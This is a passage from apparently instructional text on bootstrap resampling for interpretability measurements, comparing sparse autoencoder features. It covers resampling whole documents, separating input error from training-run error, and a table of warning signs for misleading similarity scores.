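A permutation test shows whether a score exceeds chance, but not how much the score would change with a different probe set. The *bootstrap* estimates this by resampling:

1. From *N* documents or images, draw *N* at random with replacement. Some appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all.
2. Recompute everything that depends on the data, including averages, scores and matches.
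3. Repeat this about 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

With only six inputs, the range is often too wide to be useful. For A and C, 17% of resamples leave out input 2, the only active input they share, but include at least one active input for each feature, so the cosine is 0. Another 7% include input 2 but neither of the other active inputs, so the cosine is 1. In 16%, at least one feature is never active, so the cosine is undefined. The cosine of 0.64 is therefore very weak evidence of how A and C would compare on other inputs.

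For text, resampling should use whole documents, because neighbouring words provide overlapping evidence. If a quantity has a correlation of 0.1 between words in the same document, 1,000 documents of 100 words give only as much information as about 9,200 independent words, and the true standard error is 3.3 times the estimate from resampling single words. For images, patches from one photograph or frames from one video should also be resampled as a group.

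Suvorikova and colleagues resample documents in this way, using the same draw for every pair of SAEs because errors in different pairs are related. In a simulation, their 95% intervals contained all the true values 94.5% to 95.5% of the time. The method is unreliable when rare documents matter a lot, as in their earlier example.

Resampling with replacement also creates exact copies of inputs. A copy is its original's nearest neighbour in every layer, which inflates nearest-neighbour scores. Drawing smaller samples without replacement avoids this, but the resulting range has to be adjusted for the smaller sample size.

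Even a correct bootstrap accounts only for error from the choice of inputs. For the five SAEs trained on TinyStories-1M, the difference in transport cost between family and animal stories was 0.026. Its standard error was 0.0018 from the choice of documents and 0.0038 from the choice of training runs, which Suvorikova and colleagues estimated by leaving out one SAE at a time. The 95% interval was 0.023 to 0.030 for documents alone and 0.016 to 0.037 for training runs. The first interval is enough for a claim about these five SAEs, but a claim about what such SAEs generally learn also has to allow for the error from training runs.

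### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| The score stays high after shuffling the inputs | Too many units for the number of inputs, or a large component that all activations share |
| Larger networks or dictionaries always have better best matches | The maximum comes from a longer search |
| Repeats are as far apart as unrelated features | Poor specificity, noisy training data, or images that differ mainly in layout |
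| Deleting most units or components hardly changes the score | A few dominant directions determine it |
| Removing a handful of inputs changes the nearest neighbour | Outliers, or features with very few active inputs |
| The *p*-value is tiny, but most pairs in the layer score as high | Shared responses to general properties of the inputs, or shuffling words instead of documents |
| A new probe set gives a value far outside the confidence interval | Resampling words instead of documents, rare inputs missing from the first set, or a different mix of topics |
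| The distance predicts human judgments but not removal effects | The features look alike but have different roles, or other features compensate for the removal |
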